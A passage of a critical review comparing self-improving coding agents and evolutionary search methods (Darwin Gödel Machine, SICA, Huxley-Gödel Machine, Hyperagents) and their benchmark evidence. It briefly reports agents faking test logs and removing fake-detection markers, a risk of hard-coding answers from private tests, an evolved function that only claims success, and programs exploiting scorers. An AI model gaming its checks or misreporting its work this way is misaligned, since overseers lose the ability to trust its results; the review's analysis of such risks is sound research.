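| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (as in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

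The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 40.5 points higher than the base agent, a larger gain than with the model used in the search. The base agent did no better with this newer model than with the older one, so its scaffold probably limited its score. On Polyglot, the SWE-bench agent came within two points of the agent evolved on that benchmark.

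The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. It gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points with the two Claude models, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements generalise across models. Switching the base agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised its score slightly more than the whole search did. Perhaps the search mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Better editing tools may also matter less when a task requires writing one new file.

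The small gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet casts some doubt on the key assumption, because the Polyglot agents used this model to edit themselves. Their scores rose with o3-mini, but they did not get much better at Polyglot tasks with Claude, so it is unclear why they would have become better at modifying themselves. Yet the version with a fixed modifier scored 10 points lower than the full DGM on this benchmark. The evolved tools may help more with editing an agent's large codebase than with short exercises, or part of the difference may be due to chance.

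Another run used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. Its best agent did about as well on the other languages as the agent evolved on all the languages, and far better than the base agent, so the improvements were not specific to Python.

### The private tests and the cost

The diagnosing model, o1, has access to the private tests, which could contaminate the SWE-bench scores. In principle, it could read the expected answer to a task and suggest an edit that hard-codes it. Agents in other DGM experiments faked test logs or removed markers meant to detect such fakes, so this risk is plausible.

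Zhang and colleagues reply that they found no sign of memorised tests when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand, and that the improvements often carried over to other models and tasks. The first reply is convincing within its limits, since text replacement and conversation summaries don't contain the answers to particular Django bugs. The instructions for o1 also call for general improvements.

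The second reply is only partly relevant. The tests with other models used the same SWE-bench tasks, so an agent with hard-coded answers would have done well on them too. The Polyglot result is much better evidence, because the SWE-bench agent doubled the base score on a benchmark its search had never used. Outright cheating therefore seems unlikely, but the search could still have favoured features that happen to suit these 200 tasks, and the 50.0% is not a held-out score.

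The other problem is that the comparison gave every version the same number of iterations but different budgets. A SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the fixed-modifier and no-archive versions cost about $10,000 each. With $22,000, the fixed-modifier search could have produced about 175 children instead of 80.

The DGM costs more partly because it produces more working children to test. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing 41 working children costs about $14,000, compared with about $9,000 for 26, before any larger tests. Better agents also tend to cost more to run, presumably because they make several attempts at each task.

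Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stops improving. This is reasonable if the cheaper search had in fact stopped. The fixed-modifier version improved slowly, which suggests that spending more on it would have helped little, but they did not test it with an equal budget. They also note that Polyglot is much cheaper to run, at about $5 for 60 tasks with o3-mini, and that human engineers are expensive too.

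### SICA: always building on the best agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system, SICA, developed at about the same time. SICA also edits its own code and keeps a record of all its earlier versions. The main difference is that the best version so far always makes the next edit. That version also reads the record and decides what to improve, without a separate model for diagnosis.

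SICA judges versions on cost and speed as well as accuracy. The utility of a version is

U = 0.5 p + 0.25 (1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, t/300)),

where p is its benchmark score between 0 and 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. The system stops an agent after 300 seconds and then halves its utility. With these weights, 10 points of accuracy are worth the same as saving $2 or one minute per problem. A version can therefore become the next parent by getting cheaper or faster even if it solves no more tasks.

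The starting agent was more sophisticated than the DGM's. It could pass work to sub-agents, and a second model checked on it every 30 seconds and could stop it if it got stuck. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work, lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. The benchmarks included 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, whose tasks resemble programming competition problems.

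| Iteration | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | $1.91 | 130.2 s |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 | 148.3 s |
| 8 | 27% | 64% | $2.03 | 128.5 s |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 | 126.3 s |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | $1.66 | 113.3 s |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 | 117.1 s |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 | 114.5 s |

The headline result, a rise from 17% to 53%, uses the highest score in the run. SWE-bench scores went up and down a lot, and with 50 tasks, some of this variation is probably chance. But six of the last seven versions scored 44% or more, so the improvement is unlikely to be only luck. LiveCodeBench scores changed much less.

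As in the DGM, better file editing was one of the first gains. SICA could at first only overwrite whole files, but it soon added tools for editing parts of them. It later built a tool for finding where a function or variable is defined. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit kept the initial score low, so part of the gain came from working faster.

A second experiment, on AIME and GPQA, brought little improvement. SICA often passed these questions to a sub-agent that ran on o3-mini, which was already good at them. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. Scaffold changes seem to help more when a task requires many actions, such as finding and editing files, than when it mainly requires reasoning.

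SICA's 53% and the DGM's 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified were measured under different conditions, so they don't show that SICA is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), which lists both results, notes that SICA used a random subset of the benchmark and the DGM a staged one. The starting agents and time limits also differed. The same paper cites a 2026 system that scored much higher, reaching 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a different model.

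The greedy version of the DGM is a closer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to copy SICA's rule for choosing parents. Its score of 39.7% suggests that always building on the best agent is a disadvantage, though this version leaves out SICA's cost and time scores and its way of choosing improvements. Robeyns and colleagues report a related weakness in SICA, where early ideas strongly influenced later ones and a poor first idea, such as focusing on how to cache open files, often led to a series of similar proposals. The full DGM can return to an agent from before the poor idea, but SICA can do so only if that agent still has the highest utility.

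## Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: selecting for descendants and editing the editor

The DGM and SICA both favour parents with high benchmark scores, but a search needs parents with good descendants, and high-scoring agents may not produce them. For example, an agent could solve many tasks with code so tangled that later edits usually break it. The procedure that directs the edits is another weak point, because in the DGM, o1's diagnosis step stays the same however much the agents improve.

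The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) addresses the first problem by evaluating an agent on how its descendants perform. Hyperagents addresses the second by letting an agent rewrite the procedure that proposes and makes the edits.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues built HGM on the DGM's published code. They use "metaproductivity" for an agent's capacity to lead to better agents later on, and they measure it over a clade, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants. (The system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades.) The clade metaproductivity of an agent a, or CMP, is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

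CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where a′ ranges over a and all its eventual descendants, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. This version assumes that the search can tell which agent is best. The general definition uses the score of whichever agent the search would pick.

Most of those descendants don't exist yet when the search has to choose a parent, so HGM makes an estimate from the results it already has. It counts the tasks that the agent and its current descendants have solved and divides by the number they have attempted. Here is a small tree with invented results, in which every agent has attempted ten tasks:

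| Parent | Its own result | Its two children | Whole clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 4 and 3 of 10 | 13 of 30 | 0.43 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 | 0.57 |

A is a better agent than B, but both of A's children are worse than A, while both of B's are better than B. HGM therefore favours B, whereas the DGM's rule would make A 2.7 times as likely as B to have the next child, since both have two working children and only their own scores differ.

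The estimate also rests on 30 results instead of ten, so it is less noisy than an agent's own score. But it is an average, while CMP concerns the best agent in the clade, so the estimate is too low for a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones. HGM partly corrects this by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

A harder problem is that children inherit most of their parent's code. A clade may score well because its founder had good tools, even if none of its members is better at editing agents. Clade metaproductivity is therefore a sensible guide to where to continue the search, but a high value is not direct evidence that an agent is good at improving itself.

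### Choosing between a new agent and another test

The DGM tests each child on at least ten tasks as soon as it exists. HGM separates the two steps and takes one small decision at a time:

1. If N test runs have taken place and N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, HGM creates a new agent. Otherwise it runs another test.
2. To create an agent, it draws a random number for every possible parent from a distribution based on the results of that parent's clade. The parent with the highest number edits its own code.
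3. To run a test, it makes the same kind of draw using each agent's own results. The winner attempts one new task.

The first rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. An agent that fails its first few tasks is unlikely to get many more, so the search wastes fewer tests on it.

The random draws are a standard method called Thompson sampling. For a clade with S successes and F failures, the distribution is

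Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)).

τ starts at 1 and rises as the budget runs out, which narrows the distributions and makes the choice less random. In the example, A has Beta(14, 18) and B has Beta(18, 14), so B gets the higher number about 85% of the time. When half the budget is gone, τ is 2 and B gets the higher number about 92% of the time. The four children are also included in the draw, and B's children will often get a higher number than B. The search then continues mainly in B's branch but can still return to A's.

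At the end of the search, HGM compares agents at a chosen percentile, apparently the first, of the estimated distribution of each agent's true score, and picks the agent with the highest value. This favours agents that have been tested on many tasks. An agent that solved 40 of 60 tasks would beat one that solved three out of three, because three successes are compatible with a much lower true score.

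### How well the estimate predicts, and what it gained

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's predicted value with the best score among its descendants in finished search trees. They excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from HGM's prediction, so that the score being predicted wasn't used to make the prediction. For the DGM and SICA, the prediction was the agent's own score. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more tests.

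| Correlation | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score was a weak predictor in both older systems, which supports the idea behind HGM. The size of HGM's advantage is less certain. The SICA and DGM columns use the same predictor, yet their weighted correlations on SWE-bench differ by 0.16, probably because each was measured on the tree its own method had grown. Part of HGM's higher correlation could therefore come from its tree, and a cleaner test would apply both predictors to the same tree. HGM's unweighted lead on SWE-bench is also small.

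In the main comparison, all three searches started from the same agent and had up to 800 test runs. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, one size of the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the agents and another solved the tasks.

| Search | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | none | 20.3% | none |
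| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM beat the DGM by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, and no error ranges are given, so the result can't establish that HGM finds better agents. The difference in allocated processor time is much larger, with the DGM using 2.4 times as much as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as much on Polyglot. But both had the same budget of test runs, and HGM runs edits and tests in parallel without waiting for slow ones, so much of the difference probably comes from less idle time, not from choosing better parents.

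A larger search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 test runs. It raised the agent's score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%, above the best human-designed agent using that model on the public leaderboard. Because those 500 tasks had also guided the search, Wang and colleagues ran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, which shares 93 of its 300 tasks with Verified.

| Agent and model | Unseen Lite tasks | All Lite tasks |
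|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent (human-designed), GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

The agent gained 5.3 points on unseen tasks, about two thirds of its gain on the search tasks, so most of the improvement generalized. The claim of human-level agent design is based on the agent's result with GPT-5, which matched the best officially checked entry on the leaderboard. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two top systems use different models and their scores don't separate the quality of the scaffold from that of the model. There is also no score for the starting agent on GPT-5, so it is unclear how much the evolved code added. The comparison on GPT-5 mini is fairer, and on unseen tasks the two agents differ by about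 one task.

Wang and colleagues also read the agents' code changes and highlight one that, they say, made an agent carry out several self-modifications in response to a single instruction. The code they print includes a function for resolving errors automatically, but it only writes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and then reports success. An edit can look like better self-improvement without working as described, so claims about improvers need measurements of what they produce.

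### What the optimality theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with access to the true CMP of every agent could do what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Only the score of the final agent counts, and nothing earned along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what happened before.
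- The machine knows exactly how agents will be scored.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing, each self-modification costs one unit, and the total budget is finite and known.

In this setting, the Gödel machine's only choice after each edit is whether to continue from the parent or the child. The true CMP gives the expected final score for each, so choosing the higher one is optimal. The proof is short because CMP already captures how a lineage will turn out, which is difficult to determine.

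The theorem gives a reason to consider an agent's descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that HGM searches well. HGM can only estimate CMP by averaging past test results, and the theorem doesn't limit how far choices based on that estimate may fall short of the best ones. The theorem also assumes that proofs use no resources, which removes a central difficulty of the original Gödel Machine.

### Hyperagents: putting the editor inside the program

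The idea of a scaffold that rewrites itself predates the DGM. Wang and colleagues credit the first experiments to the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) and Gödel Agent (2024). Ren and colleagues note in their survey that Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, a technique called monkey patching.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit of the DGM. The DGM's agents solve coding tasks and also edit code, so getting better at the tasks may make them better editors, but getting better at a task like writing poetry would not. For tasks outside coding, the DGM therefore needs a separate editor, and the task scores don't select for a good one.

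A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta-agent edits the program, including its own code. If the scaffold is Σ = (Σ_task, Σ_meta) and R is the archive of earlier programs and results, then

Σ′ = A_Σ_meta(Σ, R).

Here o1 does not supply an issue d, so the meta-agent must choose what to change. A good change to Σ_meta affects every later edit in that lineage unless a descendant removes it.

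Both parts start very simple. The task agent makes one model call and returns the reply. The meta-agent can run shell commands and edit files, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. A round works much as in the DGM, with the parent's meta-agent editing a copy of the whole program.

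The rule for choosing parents differs slightly from the DGM's, because the score at which an agent becomes a likely parent rises with the mean score of the top three agents. An agent that solves half the tasks always has a performance factor of 0.5 in the DGM, but here its factor falls to 0.12 when the top-three mean is 0.7.

The meta-agent can rewrite prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls. It cannot change the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to keep the system from gaming the evaluator and to keep runs comparable. They also report preliminary trials in which the system changed the rule for choosing parents.

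### Results in coding, reviewing and robotics

On Polyglot, with the same models and number of iterations as the DGM, the hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, most of which was unseen during the search. The DGM had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, so an editable meta-agent did no better at coding than the DGM's hand-written diagnosis, though it came close without instructions designed for coding.

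A second experiment combined two other tasks in each run of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In reward design, it wrote the function that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the held-out test. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the searches.

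| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, meta-agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
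| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement in judgement, which is more like 0.5 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Figures in one hyperagent's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so an agent that always gave the same valid answer would score around 0.5.

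In the robot task, the obvious reward for height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised DGM often got stuck on standing tall. The median scores are close despite this difference.

The most important comparison is with the version whose meta-agent was fixed. In most runs, that version never produced a reviewer that gave valid answers, so letting the meta-agent change clearly helped. But the fixed meta-agent was the initial one, which had hardly any instructions. The DGM with hand-customised instructions did nearly as well as hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that a search can build a useful meta-agent from a very poor one, but it provides less evidence about whether a search can improve on a good one.

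Five runs is also a small sample. If the significance tests compared five pairs of runs, p < 0.05 would require a one-sided test and a win in all five pairs. Removing the archive also removes selection, so the result without an archive is hard to interpret, as it was for the DGM.

A run of 100 iterations used about 84 million tokens, of which 33 million went into the edits.

### Whether a learned editor helps in a new domain

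Better task scores don't show which half of a hyperagent improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the editors separately on a third kind of task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They define

imp@k = (test score of the best agent after k edits) − (test score of the starting agent),

and keep the meta-agent fixed during those k edits. A high value must then come from an editor that was already good at the start.

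They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing the one whose descendants had the largest average gain over its own score. Each generation of descendants counted 0.6 times as much as the one before. They also required at least three descendants, but without that requirement, parent A in the earlier example would get −0.15 and B would get +0.15. Unlike in HGM's estimate, an agent's high starting score does not count in its favor.

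In the test, they transferred either the whole hyperagent or only one of its parts. They used the initial version of any part they did not transfer.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

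All five runs with only the evolved meta-agent did far better than the five with the initial one, and the transferred task agent added almost nothing. The test is well designed, and chance is unlikely to explain the result. Within 50 edits, the evolved meta-agents came close to the score of a human-designed grader, which was 0.670 on the same test tasks. Meta-agents from the customised DGM produced no gains in this domain.

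The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the gain is learning to give a valid grade. Grading a proof also resembles reviewing a paper, since both involve reading a technical text and giving a verdict. An editor that had learned to write checklists and decision rules for reviews would already have skills that help with grading proofs. Transfer to a very different task would be stronger evidence.

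Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to two features that the meta-agents had added: a log of scores that shows whether recent changes are helping, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, the memory recorded that a version of the reviewer had become too lenient and accepted 94% of papers, which cut its accuracy to 52%. The next edit gave the reviewer clearer grounds for rejection. These features probably helped, but the experiment swapped whole meta-agents, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

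*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar arrangement to design optimisation algorithms. One agent edits both itself and the agent that writes the algorithms.

### Comparing relatives, or not testing at all

HGM improves the choice of parent, but each edit still starts from one failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep HGM's search and give the editor more to compare. They use three kinds of edit:

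| Edit | What the agent reads before changing its code |
|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | Its record of one failed task |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Its records of two tasks, at least one of them a failure |
| Cross-lineage hybridisation | Its record of a failed task and another lineage's record of the same task |

In hybridisation, the failing agent reads how its relative approached the task and adapts the idea to its own code. The two programs are not spliced together, as the name, which comes from genetics, might suggest. The comparisons use records from earlier tests, so they need no extra test runs. The search also favours tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes it more likely that two lineages have tried the same one.

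Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which each task requires several features of the scaffold to work. For example, an agent might fail one task that needs search, editing and testing, and another that needs editing and memory. Any of the three features could have caused the first failure, but if both failures have the same cause, it must be editing. They prove that comparisons raise the chance of repairing a real fault, but the proof assumes that the comparison is sound. If search caused the first failure and memory the second, comparing the two would wrongly identify editing as the cause.

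Liu and colleagues report that the search raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%, and that the resulting scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They note that 93.3% is above GPT-5's score, but the GPT-5 figure comes from a public leaderboard, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do with the evolved scaffold.

ELITE, the evaluation-free method of Ren and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and gives the editor no test results at all. Each generation has two stages:

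1. The model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes several improvements. Separate copies of the same parent each implement one of them.
2. The model compares the copies that still run. It looks for changes that work together, duplicate each other, conflict, or are incomplete or too complicated, and writes a compatible selection into one new version of the parent.

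The new version replaces the parent if it passes automatic checks of its main functions. These checks test whether the agent runs, but not whether it solves more tasks. A harmful change could therefore stay in the lineage if the agent still ran.

ELITE scored almost as well as the searches that run tests. In the SWE-bench Pro comparison mentioned earlier, ELITE scored 85.6%, the DGM 86.7% and HGM 88.3%. ELITE took about a ninth of the DGM's time and a third of HGM's. Without further changes, ELITE's agent scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot. HGM finished only about one task ahead of the DGM, so the choice of parent may matter less than HGM's design implies when a strong model writes the edits.

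### How far the improver has improved

The maths-grading experiment is the best evidence among these systems that a search can improve its own improver. It gives the old and new editors the same starting agent and the same number of edits, then measures the agents they produce. SePO's comparison of an evolved prompt agent with a hand-written one supports the same conclusion, with smaller gains. The DGM's experiments are less direct evidence because they compare whole searches. HGM, the Mendel Gödel Machine and ELITE mainly report better agents, which leaves open whether later versions were better editors.

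A run of hyperagents includes 100 iterations, but the transfer test measures only two versions of the editor, the initial one and one chosen from the finished archive. The experiment therefore can't distinguish steady improvement from one large early gain, such as learning to read the test results, followed by little progress.

In a second stage, Zhang and colleagues let transferred hyperagents continue to edit themselves for 200 iterations on maths grading and compared them with hyperagents that started from scratch. The transferred hyperagents had a median score of 0.640 and the others 0.610, with widely overlapping intervals and no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains become harder to achieve near the top, which is plausible but would also make compounding difficult to detect. In another search, which started from the human-designed grader, a transferred meta-agent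 raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the editor improved again.

So the improver has been shown to improve once, from a weak starting point, but not yet over successive rounds. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. A direct test would take editors from several points in one lineage, say after 0, 25, 50 and 100 iterations, and give each the same task agent and 50 edits. If imp@50 rose from each editor to the next, the gains would be accumulating. It would also help to start with a competent editor, since better instructions and memory may soon stop improving what a frozen model can do.

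## How much of the gain is due to evolution

The table shows one result from each main system. The start is the system's initial version or, if a run had no single starting point, the best-known or hand-written alternative.

| System (what it varied) | Model | Test | Start | End | Strongest baseline | Search cost | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder (prompts) | PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 60.5% | 83.9% | OPRO, 80.2% | Over 100,000 questions | Yes |
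| EvoPrompt (prompts) | Alpaca-7b | Seven classification sets | 71.1% | 77.1% | APE, 73.8% | About 20,000 calls per task | Yes |
| GEPA (prompts) | Qwen3 8B | Six benchmarks | 45.2 | 54.9 | GRPO, 48.9 | 3,936 rollouts per benchmark | Yes |
| Meta Agent Search (workflows) | GPT-3.5 | MGSM | 39.0% | 53.4% | Best hand-designed agent, 39.0% | About $300 | Yes |
| AFlow (workflows) | GPT-4o-mini | Six benchmarks | 72.8 | 80.3 | Five answers combined, 76.0 | About $44 in an outside run | Yes |
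| AlphaEvolve (task programs) | Gemini 2.0 | Packing 26 circles | 2.634 | 2.636 | Earlier record, 2.634 | Not published | Not needed (exact check) |
| SICA (own code) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 17% | 53% | None | About $7,000 | No |
| DGM (own code) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | OpenHands, 51.0% | About $22,000 | No |
| HGM (own code) | GPT-5 mini | Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | 34.8% | 40.1% | SWE-agent, 39.6% | 8,000 test runs | Yes |
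| Hyperagents (own code and editor) | o3-mini | Full Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | DGM, 30.7% | 80 edits | Mostly |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems. The DGM gained 30 points and HGM about five, but the DGM started with an agent that could only overwrite whole files, and its score comes from the tasks that guided the search. HGM started with a better agent and a newer model, and its score comes from tasks the search never used. The scales also differ. In circle packing, where the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximise the sum of their radii, AlphaEvolve gained only 0.07%, but it improved on the best published result.

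A rise in score can come from extra computation, luck in picking the winner, a weak starting point, or building on earlier discoveries, and only the last is specific to evolution.

### What the same computation achieves without evolution

The simplest control is to have the model write many programs from the task description alone and keep the best. Researchers usually generate as many programs for this control as for the evolutionary search, although an evolved program takes more compute to write.

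In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers bill for models, evolutionary search uses. They replayed the logs of 600 runs, in which three evolutionary systems worked on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, and compared them with 8,000 independently written programs per task. Each evolved proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt includes the current program and part of the archive. An independent program used 4,000 to 6,000, so almost six could be written with the tokens used for one evolved proposal.

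The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best independent score for the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems, after Oved and colleagues removed programs that exploited the scorer.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points out in a triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
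| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. Oved and colleagues conclude that the lead used to justify these systems is often an artifact of how search effort is counted. Their figures support a weaker claim, because evolution's average lead was only 9% with equal numbers of programs and fell to 7% when tokens were counted instead. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead was about 30% either way. The choice of task and model affected the lead far more than whether programs or tokens were counted.

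A small percentage difference can also be important. A 4% lead in circle packing is about fifty times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier record, so independent programs from GPT-5 mini fell far short of that record. More samples would not have helped much on this task, since the last doubling added nothing. The evolved scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds.

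*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling, in four domains. Sequential sampling puts a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors into the prompt and ignores their scores.

| Domain | Evolutionary system | Budget | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
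| Nine maths problems from AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | Matched or beat it on 4 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
| Agent scaffolds for AIME | ShinkaEvolve, Meta Agent Search | 50 scaffolds for sampling, at least as many tests for the others | About level with ShinkaEvolve | Not run |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours each | Matched or beat it on 2 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
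| Ten combinatorial optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs each | Beat it on 8 | Beat it on 8 |

Sequential sampling is partly evolutionary, because new programs can inherit ideas from earlier ones. It lacks only selection by score. In the machine-learning competitions, it did much better than independent sampling, which suggests that earlier programs were useful even without selection.

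The count makes the maths result look more secure than it is, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. On the touching-spheres problem in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues expect iterative methods to do better on this sort of problem, because in its first answer a model usually builds a construction from scratch instead of extending a known one.

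They also found that people's choices about the set-up could matter more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints in the prompt had a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

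### Building on the best program so far

Independent sampling may be too simple for some problems. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) uses a slightly more complex search, which keeps only the best program found so far instead of an archive. In each round, a frozen model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

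On circle packing, this method scored 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours and with about 7,200 model replies. Repeatedly editing the original program never reached that score. The method also beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's overlap problem. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, it did no better than repeated sampling, and both scored below AlphaEvolve. Beck and colleagues matched the number of replies rather than tokens, but both methods give the model only one program, so the difference in token use is probably smaller than it would be if one of them used an archive.

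The archive has also seemed unnecessary in larger tests. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search procedures on three maths problems with four open models, using more than 3.1 million model replies. The baseline procedure always edits the best program found so far. Enlarging the archive did not significantly improve results on its own, and occasionally choosing a parent from the whole history instead helped in some cases and hurt in others. No procedure was reliably best, and complex ones modelled on OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler ones.

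The DGM's results suggest the opposite, since it did worse when it always built on the best agent. Chance may explain part of the difference, but an archive may also be more useful for agents because their scores are noisy. A search that always builds on the top scorer can get stuck with an agent that was only lucky, whereas circle packing avoids this problem because its scores are exact.

Evolution has a clear advantage on some practical tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for small programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had ten runs of 64 proposals each. Three evolutionary versions kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after its first few programs. Giving each method the same number of tokens would have allowed prompting more attempts, but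 they might not have changed much, since it had almost stopped improving.

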